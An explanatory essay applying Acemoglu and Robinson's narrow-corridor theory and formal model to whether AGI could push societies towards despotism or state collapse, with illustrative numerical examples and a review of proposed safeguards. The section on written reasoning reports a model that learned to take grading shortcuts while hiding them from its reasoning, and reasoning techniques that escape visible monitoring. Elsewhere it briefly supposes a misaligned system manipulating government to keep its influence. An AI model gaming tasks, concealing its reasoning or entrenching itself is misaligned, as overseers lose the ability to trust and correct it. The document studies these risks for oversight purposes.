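# The Narrow Corridor and AGI: Could Advanced AI Push Free Societies Towards Despotism or State Collapse?

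## Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and the University of Chicago political scientist James Robinson examine where political liberty comes from and why it is so rare. They argue that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society. The state has to be strong enough to keep order, settle disputes and provide services, and ordinary people have to be organised well enough to control it. If the state becomes much more powerful than society, the result is despotism, but if society becomes much more powerful, the state is too weak to protect anyone. The corridor is the band between those two conditions.

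Acemoglu and Robinson built the theory to explain history and economic development, but other writers have since applied it to technology. In 2025 Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier used it to ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push free societies out of the corridor and, if so, whether towards despotism or state collapse. AGI is roughly AI that matches skilled adults across a wide range of mental work.

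The book takes its idea of liberty from John Locke. People are free when they live without violence and intimidation and can make choices about their lives without fear of arbitrary punishment or "draconian social sanctions", a phrase from the book quoted in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*. Neighbours, clans and castes can take away people's freedom just as governments can, and a society without a state often keeps the peace through strict customs that leave individuals very little choice. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "cage of norms", and one reason they want a capable state is that it can break the cage.

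Acemoglu and Robinson put less faith in constitutions. Acemoglu told MIT News that no clever design can guarantee liberty, because it comes out of a messy process in which people mobilise and defend it themselves.

### The map and its three Leviathans

The book's central diagram plots the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical axis. In the speech *Nobel Laureate*, Acemoglu (2024) defined societal power as people's ability to organise collective action, live by their own norms and take part in politics even against repression. State power, or state capacity, covers what state institutions can do and how strong the elites who control them are. It can therefore be used to repress people or to serve them. Tax records, for example, can help fund schools or help a ruler find his opponents.

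Acemoglu and Robinson divide this map into three regions and name each after Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's word for a state powerful enough to end the war of all against all.

The Despotic Leviathan, in the upper left, is a state that can impose its wishes without any input from society. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is China. By the fourth century BCE, Chinese rulers influenced by the politician and theorist Shang Yang were building the centralised state that became the Qin empire. In *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, a lecture at the World Bank, Acemoglu and Robinson quote Shang Yang's view that "when the people are weak, the state is strong". A ruler who follows that advice will use some of his power to weaken society, which makes society easier to weaken further, so countries in this region drift towards the left-hand edge of the map.

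The Absent Leviathan sits at the lower right, where society is strong and the state is weak or missing. *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2016) illustrates this with the Tiv of pre-colonial Nigeria. Tiv communities distrusted anyone who accumulated power and used accusations of witchcraft to weaken them. Their fear was reasonable, since a group with a little authority over the rest may use it to get more. But the Tiv's norms could only stop political hierarchy from forming, not control a state that already existed. The safe course was therefore never to have a state, which meant going without the courts and public services that one can supply.

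The corridor runs between these regions and contains the Shackled Leviathan, a strong state that society monitors and constrains. England is a standard example, and the lecture includes evidence from the village of Swallowfield, where some of the inhabitants wrote themselves a constitution in December 1596. They agreed to meet every month, speak in turn without interruption, and keep a paper book of their decisions. They were of middling rank, and none was rich enough to be among the village's 11 taxpayers in the parliamentary tax return of 1594. Yet people like them served as the constables, jurors and overseers of the poor through whom the Tudor state governed the countryside. On this reading, much of the demand for a more capable English state came from below.

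Real countries do not always fit one of the three labels. In the 2016 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson describe Colombia as a "Paper Leviathan", a state that exists but performs few of a state's functions. One paramilitary front there had its own written statutes, collected taxes, built roads and ran a health clinic, within sight of the main road between the country's two biggest cities. A weak state can also be brutal. Colombian soldiers murdered civilians, perhaps as many as 3,000, and dressed the bodies as guerrillas to collect bonuses.

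### The Red Queen effect

Staying in the corridor takes constant effort from both state and society. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice and the Red Queen run as fast as they can and end up where they started. In an interview with Nick Spencer, Robinson described it as a race in which the state tries to regulate society while society tries to make the state accountable. If society stops running, "the Shackled Leviathan can turn quickly into a despotic one" (quoted from the book in Advisor Perspectives' *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?*, 2020). Acemoglu and Robinson note that the analogy is imperfect, because running in the corridor makes both state and society stronger.

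Acemoglu gives two reasons for this. One is competition between a state and a society of similar strength. When the state takes on new powers, people have cause to organise to control it and some chance of succeeding. In Britain between 1758 and 1833, as the state's revenue and staff grew, popular protest changed from local quarrels into national campaigns run by associations. Acemoglu and Robinson take this example from the historian Charles Tilly.

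The other reason is trust. People who know that a politician cannot seize the budget or misuse government records will tolerate higher taxes and more data collection. Society's control therefore gives the state money and information that a despot would have to take by force. Outside the corridor neither mechanism works, and strengthening either the state or society tends to weaken the other.

Both mechanisms can fail inside the corridor too. According to a Cato Institute review, the book also describes a "zero-sum" Red Queen, in which one side gains only what the other loses, with the Weimar Republic and Allende's Chile as examples. Acemoglu also says that trust is easier to destroy than to build.

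The theory disputes two familiar positions. Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama have held that countries should build a capable state first and spread political power later. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the successful cases, including classical Athens and early modern England, did both at once, and that a state formed without society's cooperation will use its capacity to repress society. Friedrich Hayek, meanwhile, worried in the 1940s that the growing welfare state would lead to serfdom. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that a growing state is tolerable if society's power grows with it. They think this happened in Sweden in the 1930s, when a coalition of workers and farmers expanded the state and kept control of it.

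### The formal model

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) turns the map of the corridor into a game-theoretic model. The *American Political Science Review* published the article online in August 2022 and in print in 2023. The article uses the terms "inclusive", "despotic" and "weak" for states that the book calls Shackled, Despotic and Absent Leviathans.

The two players in the game are society and the elite that controls the state. Society has capacity $x$ and the state has capacity $s$, each between 0 and 1. The players fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if $s$ is at least as large as $x$ plus a random term, which stands for luck and other unforeseeable factors. The elite's chance of winning is therefore $H(s-x)$, where $H$ is the cumulative distribution function of the random term.

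If one side adds a small amount of capacity, its chance of winning rises by that amount times $h(s-x)$, where $h$ is the density of $H$. So $h$ measures the incentive to invest. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that $h$ is symmetric with a single peak at zero, so the incentive is greatest when the two sides are level. When one side is far ahead, a little more capacity barely changes either side's chance of winning. Economists who study contests call this the discouragement effect.

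The model also assumes that capacity decays at a constant rate $d$ (delta in the article), so each side must keep investing to maintain its capacity. Finally, it assumes that capacity is harder to build when a side has little of it. Below a threshold $g$ (gamma in the article), each unit of investment costs an extra $g-x$ for society or $g-s$ for the elite. The article's example is a tax system. A government has to train, pay and supervise officials across the whole country before the system works, but once they are in place, raising more revenue is comparatively easy.

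In the basic version each generation of players lives briefly and thinks only about its own conflict. It invests until the marginal cost of one more unit equals the marginal benefit $h$. Away from the limits of 0 and 1, that gives two differential equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\max\left\{(c_x')^{-1}\big(h(x-s)-\max\{g_x-x,\,0\}\big),\;0\right\}-d$$

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\max\left\{(c_s')^{-1}\big(h(s-x)-\max\{g_s-s,\,0\}\big),\;0\right\}-d$$

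Here $c'$ is the marginal cost of investment, and its inverse $(c')^{-1}$ gives the amount of investment that a given benefit justifies. The equation subtracts the extra marginal cost of being below the threshold from the incentive $h$, converts the remainder into the investment it justifies (never less than zero), and then subtracts decay.

Acemoglu and Robinson prove that this system has three stable outcomes:

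- $x=1$ and $s=1$, the inclusive state.
- $x=0$ and $s$ somewhere between its threshold and 1, the despotic state.
- $s=0$ and $x$ somewhere between its threshold and 1, the weak state.

Which of the three outcomes a country reaches depends on where it starts. The proof holds the income at stake fixed, so the contest alone produces these outcomes, without any differences in wealth, geography or culture.

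The model achieves this clarity by treating millions of people as a single player called "society". Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of the book, argued that the state and society both need to be broken down further, because much of what matters happens within them, and that some historical examples run against the thesis. That seems right, and it means the model can't explain what happens when a society splits into hostile camps or members of an elite fight each other.

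The model does help answer another objection. The reviewer for the Cato Institute argued that state power and social power cannot both keep growing, since an all-powerful state cannot coexist with a society that is all-powerful in resisting it. In the equations, however, both sides' capacities can grow together, and the odds of winning depend only on the gap between them. At $x=s=1$, both sides are at maximum capacity and each wins half the time.

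### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration made up to show the equations at work, and do not come from the article. Let

$$h(z)=\tfrac{15}{16}(1-z^2)^2$$

for gaps $z$ between −1 and 1. Let marginal cost be 0.4 plus the amount invested, for both sides, with $d=0.1$ and $g=0.3$. (Equal costs are a simplification. The theorem assumes that the two sides' costs differ slightly.)

Above the threshold, a side invests $h-0.4$, if that is positive, and loses 0.1 to decay. It therefore grows when $h$ is more than 0.5, which happens when the gap is less than about 0.52, and this range is the corridor in this example. The example compares two countries, each with and without a sudden increase of 0.5 in the state's capacity.

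| Starting point $(x, s)$ | Gap | $h$ | Initial change per unit of time, each side | Final point $(x, s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.92 | +0.42 | (1, 1) |
| the same, with 0.5 added to $s$: (0.4, 1.0) | 0.6 | 0.38 | −0.10 | (0, 0.52) |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.38 | −0.10 | (0.52, 0) |
| the same, with 0.5 added to $s$: (0.7, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.92 | +0.42 | (1, 1) |

The first country becomes an inclusive state if left alone. With the extra state capacity, the gap jumps to 0.6, and the incentive to invest (0.38) is now below the marginal cost of even the first bit of investment (0.4). Both sides stop investing, and their strength decays. Society's strength reaches zero when the state's is at 0.6. The state's strength then falls slightly further and settles at about 0.52, where the elite invests just enough to offset decay.

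The second country starts with a strong society and hardly any state. Without help, the state disappears. Adding the same 0.5 to the state's strength closes most of the gap, and the state and society both rise to 1.

The size of the push also matters. If the second country's state had gained only 0.1, it would still have disappeared, even though the gap would have been 0.5, which appears to be inside the corridor. At 0.2, the state is still below the threshold and faces the surcharge, so its capacity decays faster than the elite finds it worth rebuilding.

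### Shocks, capacity and the way back

The table shows that the same shock can free one country and ruin another. This may be the theory's most useful result, and Acemoglu and Robinson call it "conditional comparative statics". To predict how a stronger state will affect a country, one needs to know how strong its state and society were beforehand.

Acemoglu and Robinson test their theory by comparing how three places responded to the pressure of war in early modern Europe. The Swiss cantons, which had assemblies and sworn pacts, united against the Habsburgs and moved towards an inclusive state. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the Thirty Years' War and its aftermath let the ruler override the representative Estates and build a despotic state. In Montenegro, the clans were so strong that even continual fighting with the Ottomans did not produce a state. Three cases chosen to fit the theory cannot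 prove its mechanism, but they are evidence against the simple claim that war makes states.

Shocks that weaken the state work the same way. Robinson told Spencer that when the Soviet Union collapsed, Poland had the Solidarity movement and a less powerful state, and it moved into the corridor. Russia, with its security apparatus and unorganised civil society, was too far from the corridor. Acemoglu has also used the theory to explain the American failure in Afghanistan, arguing in Project Syndicate's *The Big Picture* that foreign forces could not impose a state from above on a varied society that ran on local customs.

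More surprisingly, despotic states end up with less capacity than inclusive ones. In the worked example, the despotic state settles at 0.52 and the inclusive state at 1, because the despot has nobody to compete with. With state capacity at 0.52 and society at zero, the elite already wins about 91% of conflicts, so increasing capacity further is not worthwhile.

The evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. Acemoglu and Robinson put tax revenue in 1860 at 5% of national income in Prussia and about 10% in Switzerland. But the recorded Swiss figure, 1.8%, covers only the central government. They had no figures for the cantons' taxes from that period and inferred the rest from the split between local and federal taxes in 1965 and later, so the Swiss total is a rough estimate.

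The model also suggests that a country can return to the corridor more easily soon after leaving it than later. In the example, just after the shock, cutting the strength of the first country's state from 1.0 to 0.9 would put both sides on the path to 1. Once the slide is complete, society would not begin to rebuild unless the state's strength fell from 0.52 to below about 0.28. This fits Acemoglu's view of real cases. He sees Germany's recovery of a balance after the Nazi period as grounds for hope about countries that have only recently left the corridor, but he doubts that China will move smoothly to democracy after some 2,500 years of state despotism.

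Acemoglu and Robinson also prove that if the players live long and care enough about the future, the despotic and weak outcomes disappear and every country ends up inclusive, wherever it starts. They consider it more realistic to assume that players are too impatient for this, because ruling families die out and wars destroy states, and an elite that may not be around for the next conflict has little reason to prepare for it.

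## How AGI could unbalance state and society in either direction

AGI could make governments far better at watching and controlling people. It could also give private groups abilities that governments cannot match. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that either change could push a free society out of the corridor. Their paper is conceptual, with no formal model or new data, so its argument depends on how plausible each step is.

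Justin Bullock studies public administration and lists Texas A&M University among his affiliations. Samuel Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, and Seb Krier works at Google DeepMind. They use "AGI" to mean a system that would rank in the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. Such a system could do most of a government's desk work, and as much for anyone else who had it. In a summary for the advocacy group ARI, Bullock compared liberal democracies to tightrope walkers, earlier technologies to gusts of wind, and AGI to what may be a hurricane.

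### Hammond's earlier essays

Part of the argument comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Hammond. He begins by imagining that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothing. Someone might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid in time for treatment, but the glasses would be a disaster for privacy and security. Hammond thinks people who work on AI safety give too little attention to indirect effects like these on institutions.

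In the third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond offers what he calls informed speculation about the United States into the 2040s, assuming its government barely adapts. Slow governments either fragment or retreat to a few core functions, and private companies take over other public goods, including protection against the misuse of AI. Tax audits dwindle as AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, which lose much of their work to private arbitration. By the 2040s, the world has three kinds of country: police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies whose governments run on AI.

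The essays dwell mostly on governments that become too weak. The 2025 paper gives as much attention to governments that become too strong.

### A balance that technology can shift

Bullock and colleagues start from the premise that free institutions do not keep themselves going. They describe them as a "meta-stable social equilibrium", which means roughly that the institutions survive small disturbances but a large one can tip society into a different condition. State and society stay in balance through what the paper calls "coevolution", as people resist government overreach while also demanding that government work well. (The names "Red Queen" and "Shackled Leviathan" come from Acemoglu and Robinson's book, and the paper uses neither.)

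The main precedent is industrialisation. Bullock and colleagues cite Van Noort's argument that manufacturing employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which gave ordinary people more power over elites. Democracies adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. The paper's more recent precedent is the internet, which some writers say led to both the Arab Spring and the rise of populism in Western democracies.

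Both of those technologies strengthened society. The paper's example of one that strengthened the state is the printing press, which made it easier for early modern governments to keep records and centralise. These cases make it plausible that AGI could shift the balance between state and society, but they do not show in which direction.

### The path to despotism

Surveillance takes a lot of labour. Police usually look through camera footage after someone has reported a crime, because nobody can watch every camera all the time. An AI model could watch them all continuously. Bullock and colleagues expect cheaper monitoring to lead governments to enforce existing rules more strictly and to monitor things they used to leave alone.

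AGI could make society more legible to the state. The political scientist James C. Scott popularised the term "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State* for how far a government can see, record and measure the society it rules. A state cannot tax income it does not know about, so governments keep registers and require companies to report their finances. With AGI, a government could analyse huge streams of data as they came in and predict what particular people were likely to do.

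The result could be what Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes even minor offences that officials used to overlook. Their example is the US road safety regulator's 2022 recall of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. According to the paper, the law forbids this so that traffic officers can decide which cases matter. With self-driving software, the regulator can see every rolling stop and require that there be none.

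The same strictness would seem draconian if governments applied it to people. It could also keep the law from changing, because societies often stop enforcing a rule long before they repeal it. But Bullock and colleagues also see an advantage, because automatic enforcement would expose bad laws and push legislators to fix them. That seems right for a country whose citizens can still press for change.

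A government that acts through thousands of officials needs their cooperation, and some of them may object or refuse. If AGI takes over their work and does what its controllers want, Bullock and colleagues expect very few people to end up in control, unless governments deliberately build in ways for others to take part.

The state would then gain capacity while society grew weaker, because people would find it harder to organise if the government could identify them early. The Tesla case supports only a small part of this argument, since a regulator correcting one company's product is very different from a state policing its citizens. But no step requires a ruler who sets out to become a despot, and each could look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

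### The path to an absent state

The balance would tip the other way if companies, activists and criminals adopted AGI faster than governments did. Governments can be slow to act even when the technology works. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation in which an AI system identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

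AI could also help people hide their activities. It could design financial structures too intricate for conventional analysis, or invent false identities. Even honest activity could become hard to follow if billions of AI agents acted for their users. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race" and point out that digital payments have already made activity both easier and harder to track. Electronic payment helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, while Bitcoin gave money launderers a new tool even though it records every transaction publicly.

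Public bodies may also face stronger competitors. The paper describes hypothetical "AI-native" organisations that coordinate people with hundreds or thousands of AI agents and outcompete traditional hierarchies. Hammond (2023) offers ride-sharing as a precedent. By his figures, taxis in markets like New York went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms with their own rating systems. This is good evidence that a government can lose control of an industry quickly, but weaker evidence that the same could happen to policing or the courts, where the state can use force against its rivals.

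The state would lose its legitimacy last. People who buy their security, schooling and dispute resolution privately have less reason to support a government that provides these services badly. Bullock and colleagues fear that the state would gradually become less able to govern and society less cohesive. Malicious groups could speed this up by using AGI to manipulate elections or coordinate insurgencies.

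Which path a country takes therefore depends heavily on who adopts the technology first, and the paper does not estimate who that will be. A country could also have both problems at once. For example, its police might be able to track every protester while its tax office cannot trace a large company's profits.

### Single decisions

Bullock and colleagues also expect AGI to change government from the inside at three levels, starting with individual decisions. Earlier researchers on "artificial discretion", including Bullock, argued that AI should act alone only on simple, repetitive tasks and otherwise support human judgment. Most of the more than 1,000 uses in the US government's AI inventory fit that advice. With AGI, AI agents could become "artificial bureaucrats" that exercise judgment and fill a whole role. One agent might do a policy analyst's job by having some sub-agents read regulations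 and others check case law, and a human official would then approve or reject the result.

The paper's evidence on what AI can do dates from early 2025, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, found that public models are still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling every four months. It also reports that METR's update shows some abilities still improving exponentially, although models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

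US tax audits show what government might gain from more capable AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits many people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of these audits. Bullock and colleagues attribute this partly to software that automatically opens and processes the cases. It targets these claimants because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. A more capable system could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich, though whether the IRS used it that way would still be a political choice.

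The main danger at this level is that nobody is held accountable for a bad decision. An agency can take responsibility for its AI, as it does for its staff, but it cannot punish an AI as it can punish an official. If many agencies use the same underlying model, one flaw could also cause the same harmful decision across the whole government. AI agents also may not reliably reproduce the loyalties that human officials bring to their work, including loyalty to the public.

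### The structure of agencies

The paper uses two classic accounts of bureaucracy to explain how agencies themselves might change. The sociologist Max Weber described the ideal bureaucracy as a hierarchy of offices with defined duties, written records, trained officials and general rules. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making, emphasised that people have limited time and memory and can consider only a few options, so organisations have to arrange decisions and information around those limits.

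AGI could improve either kind of agency. AI agents could fill Weber's offices, working faster than people and treating similar cases more consistently. Or a single AGI system could do a whole agency's work, copying itself when needed and sharing information among the copies. Simon's limits would then hardly apply. Such an agency would be an extreme form of what scholars call system-level bureaucracy, in which software makes the routine decisions and few or no front-line officials exercise judgment.

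Bullock and colleagues hope that such agencies would carry out the wishes of elected legislatures more faithfully, because less would be lost or distorted as instructions are passed down. But the agencies would also become more responsive to anyone else who controlled them, including a president who ignored the legislature. If nobody is in control, a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could manipulate the government to preserve its own influence.

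### Democratic input

AGI could change how citizens tell the government what they want. The paper's main example is the digital twin, an AI model of an individual citizen that predicts their political preferences and can speak or vote for them. In 2024, Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues tested a very simple version, built from a short list of each person's demographic traits and their choices between pairs of policies. Each citizen would control their own twin, unlike an AI politician.

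A good twin could take part in far more decisions than a busy person can. Bullock and colleagues suggest that if your twin represented you accurately in 99% of cases, it would be reasonable to let it stand in for you when you lacked the time or knowledge. AGI could also draft proposals and collect responses from twins and people, and elected representatives might then spend more time overseeing the system than speaking for constituents. Existing models are far from this. Majumdar and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated voters gave consistent aggregate results on simple ballots when the voting method was designed to represent preferences proportionally.

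The paper raises three concerns: whether the systems would do what citizens want, whether the twins would be accurate, and whether people would lose dignity by handing over their part in self-government. Even 99% accuracy might not be enough, because if most of the errors leaned the same way, they could decide a close vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests a further problem, because it holds that society's power comes from people organising, not just from the government knowing their opinions. Citizens who left politics to their AI twins might get the policies they wanted for years but forget how to resist a government that stopped listening.

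### AGI in the formal model

The formal model helps show when AGI would upset a country's balance between state and society. The numbers here extend the made-up example from the previous section and don't come from either source.

Suppose first that AGI adds 0.2 to the capacity of both state and society. The gap between them stays the same, so a country at (0.4, 0.5) moves to (0.6, 0.7) and continues to (1, 1). An equal boost can also save a weak state. A country at (0.7, 0.2) would normally lose its state, but the boost moves it to (0.9, 0.4). The gap is still 0.5, but the state's capacity is now above the threshold of 0.3, so both capacities grow to 1.

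AGI might instead make state capacity easier to build. Suppose replacing officials with software cuts the constant in the state's marginal cost from 0.4 to 0.25, with the amount invested still added to it. A despotic state then settles at a capacity of about 0.62 instead of 0.52, because the elite finds it worthwhile to maintain more. The table compares this with a case in which AGI also makes it easier for society to organise.

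| Starting point $(x, s)$ | Final point without AGI | If AGI cuts only the state's cost | If AGI cuts both sides' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.4, 0.85) | (1, 1) | (0, 0.62) | (1, 1) |
| (0.4, 1.0) | (0, 0.52) | (0, 0.62) | (1, 1) |

When AGI helps only the state, the first country still becomes inclusive. The state's lead grows from 0.1 to about 0.24, but then the state reaches its maximum and society catches up. In the second country, the state starts with a lead of 0.45. Without AGI the country would have stayed in the corridor, but with AGI the lead grows past 0.52, society starts to weaken, and the country becomes despotic. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that, if the same shock strengthens the state in two countries with equally strong societies, the one with the stronger state is more likely to become despotic. The results are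 mirrored if AGI helps only society, so a country at (0.85, 0.4) loses its state.

The last column shows a more encouraging case, in which AGI makes it easier both to govern and to organise. The corridor widens, and the largest gap between state and society at which both can grow rises from about 0.52 to about 0.62. Even the third country, which was heading for despotism without AGI, becomes inclusive.

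The first country avoids despotism only because the model caps each side's capacity at 1. The state reaches that cap and stops growing, which lets society catch up. AGI might raise the cap, and if it did so by enough, the state's lead would keep growing until the first country became despotic too.

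## The proposed safeguards and how well they hold up

Bullock and colleagues end their paper with recommendations for keeping free societies in the corridor, and Bullock gave US policymakers a shorter version in his summary for ARI. They want technology that protects privacy, AI systems that people can inspect, human officials with the final say, better ways for citizens to direct the government, and regulation that prepares for AGI. These are general policy directions, so most of the evidence on whether they would work comes from other research.

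### Privacy-enhancing technologies

A government can use AGI to watch everyone only if it can access everyone's data. Privacy-enhancing technologies make that access harder. Bullock and colleagues imagine encryption that adapts to new attacks, data vaults that an AI manages for their owner, and AI systems that can analyse encrypted data without seeing what is in it.

The paper's most concrete example is structured transparency, which Andrew Trask and colleagues developed. It lets someone share one attribute without handing over the whole dataset, prove that nobody has altered the data, and control what the recipient does with it afterwards. If a benefits office needs to know whether an applicant earns less than the income limit, the applicant's bank could send a verifiable yes or no without showing the office the account. The office would then have no bank records for a later government to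 search.

This protects people against a despotic state, but it could push a country towards an absent one. Money launderers and people who run fake companies also want to keep their accounts private, and a tax office that can ask only narrow questions may never learn which ones to ask. Bullock and colleagues propose "authorized privacy piercing", which would let the authorities see protected data in specific, well-defined circumstances. They do not say what the circumstances are or who would give permission.

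An access route built for honest investigators would remain available to their successors. Requiring a court warrant is the obvious safeguard, but a government that controls the courts can authorise its own access. Cryptographers can reduce this risk by splitting a key so that, for example, three of five institutions must agree to its use, but this helps only while at least three of the five are independent.

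It may be better to identify fewer people in the first place. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) proposes requiring proof of identity and location only for the most dangerous AI capabilities and leaving the rest open to everyone. The state would then focus on the people most able to challenge it by force and leave ordinary users alone.

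Limits on the state would also miss a lot of surveillance. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II*, Hammond points out that open societies leave much of it to competing private companies, through credit scores, data brokers and workplace rules. A government barred from collecting certain data might buy it instead, so the protections would have to cover companies as well.

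### Interpretability and written reasoning

Citizens and courts cannot hold an agency to account for decisions that nobody understands. Bullock and colleagues see two ways to make AI easier to inspect. One is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which parts of a neural network produce a given output. They describe it as still at an early stage, especially for large models. The other is reading the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down before it answers.

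Written reasoning is useful because it is part of how the model reaches its answer. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can get only so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back for the next step. An auditor who reads these notes might see that a benefits system rejected someone for an unlawful reason or was trying to mislead its supervisors.

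The notes help only if they are honest, and training can make them less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without properly doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model used shortcut-related terms 61% less often by the end of the run, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

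*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report that makes this look worse. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same training. If that fairly measures how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run and not part of any production model, but the comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

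A government agency that finds something alarming in an AI's reasoning will want to train it away, but the AI may then behave the same way and stop revealing it in its reasoning. The agency would do better to keep the reasoning for monitoring and correct the behaviour by other means. Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Developers could also build models that write less down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning outside visible text. Astra's use of it appeared to be limited. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research worried that developers would scale the technique up until models reasoned almost entirely without visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,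 replied that preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning was a core goal of the company's research. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Pachocki had also co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well others can monitor their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on how well Astra can be monitored, with an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

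Even so, a government that relies on written reasoning depends on a design choice by its supplier. It could require readable reasoning in its contracts, which seems a sensible minimum for decisions about people's rights. It would also need to test whether the reasoning can be trusted. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have very strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for measuring this did not exist yet.

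### Human approval of AI decisions

Bullock and colleagues recommend hybrid agencies, in which AI does much of the work and people supply judgment and accountability. In his ARI summary, Bullock suggests that AI systems explain their recommendations to a human official, who would have to formally approve high-stakes outcomes. This mainly protects against despotism, because a person can still refuse. It could also help a weak state keep its legitimacy if people are more willing to accept decisions from a person.

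The proposal assumes that officials will notice when the AI is wrong, but earlier research gives reason to doubt this. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen found that showing people an algorithm's risk score did not make their pretrial decisions more accurate, and that in some conditions it widened racial disparities because participants anchored on the score. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations.

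Newer evidence from face recognition is somewhat more encouraging. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people caught about 80% of the false matches that commercial algorithms made at their strictest setting. But they were only moderately good at telling false matches from true ones, scoring about 1 on the standard measure, d′. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, someone with that score who catches 80% of false matches also rejects around four in ten correct ones.

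The same study found that stricter settings produced fewer errors but made the remaining errors harder for people to catch. If this holds for other kinds of decisions, human review will become less effective as AI improves, because the remaining mistakes will be more convincing.

Volume is also a problem. An official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. People could instead monitor the system and step in on exceptions, or set its goals and review its overall performance. Both are more practical at scale, but neither assures individual citizens that anyone looked at their case.

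Which cases people check may matter more. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated ways of reducing payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, checking only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary human review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised that to 25. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, the combined approach brought 27 jurisdictions to their target, compared with 21 for checking flagged cases alone. So people add something by checking cases the AI did not flag, which an official who only approves its recommendations may never do. However, the simulation assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors put in front of them.

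That assumption points to a wider gap in the evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument. Work on public services has similar limits. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined how an AI system decides which of its outputs go to human reviewers, but did not test the reviewers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analysed Avola, a benefits tool that leaves final decisions to caseworkers, and warned that they might trust it too much because it seems simply to "implement the law". An eligible person could plausibly lose their benefits this way, but the analysis did not measure how often that happens.

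Human approval can still be worth requiring even if officials miss many errors. Someone has to answer for a decision, and an official who would overlook a subtle mistake in a tax assessment might well refuse an order to arrest a journalist. But a ruler can replace a handful of approving officials with loyalists much more easily than he can replace thousands of caseworkers. The law would therefore need to protect officials who refuse, and there would need to be enough approving officials that replacing them all would be difficult and conspicuous.

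### New channels for citizens

AGI could let governments consult millions of people in the detail now possible only with small groups. Bullock and colleagues propose large-scale deliberation, continuous feedback from citizens, and digital twins. These proposals address both despotism and state collapse, since a government that hears from its citizens may be less likely to oppress them and more likely to keep their support.

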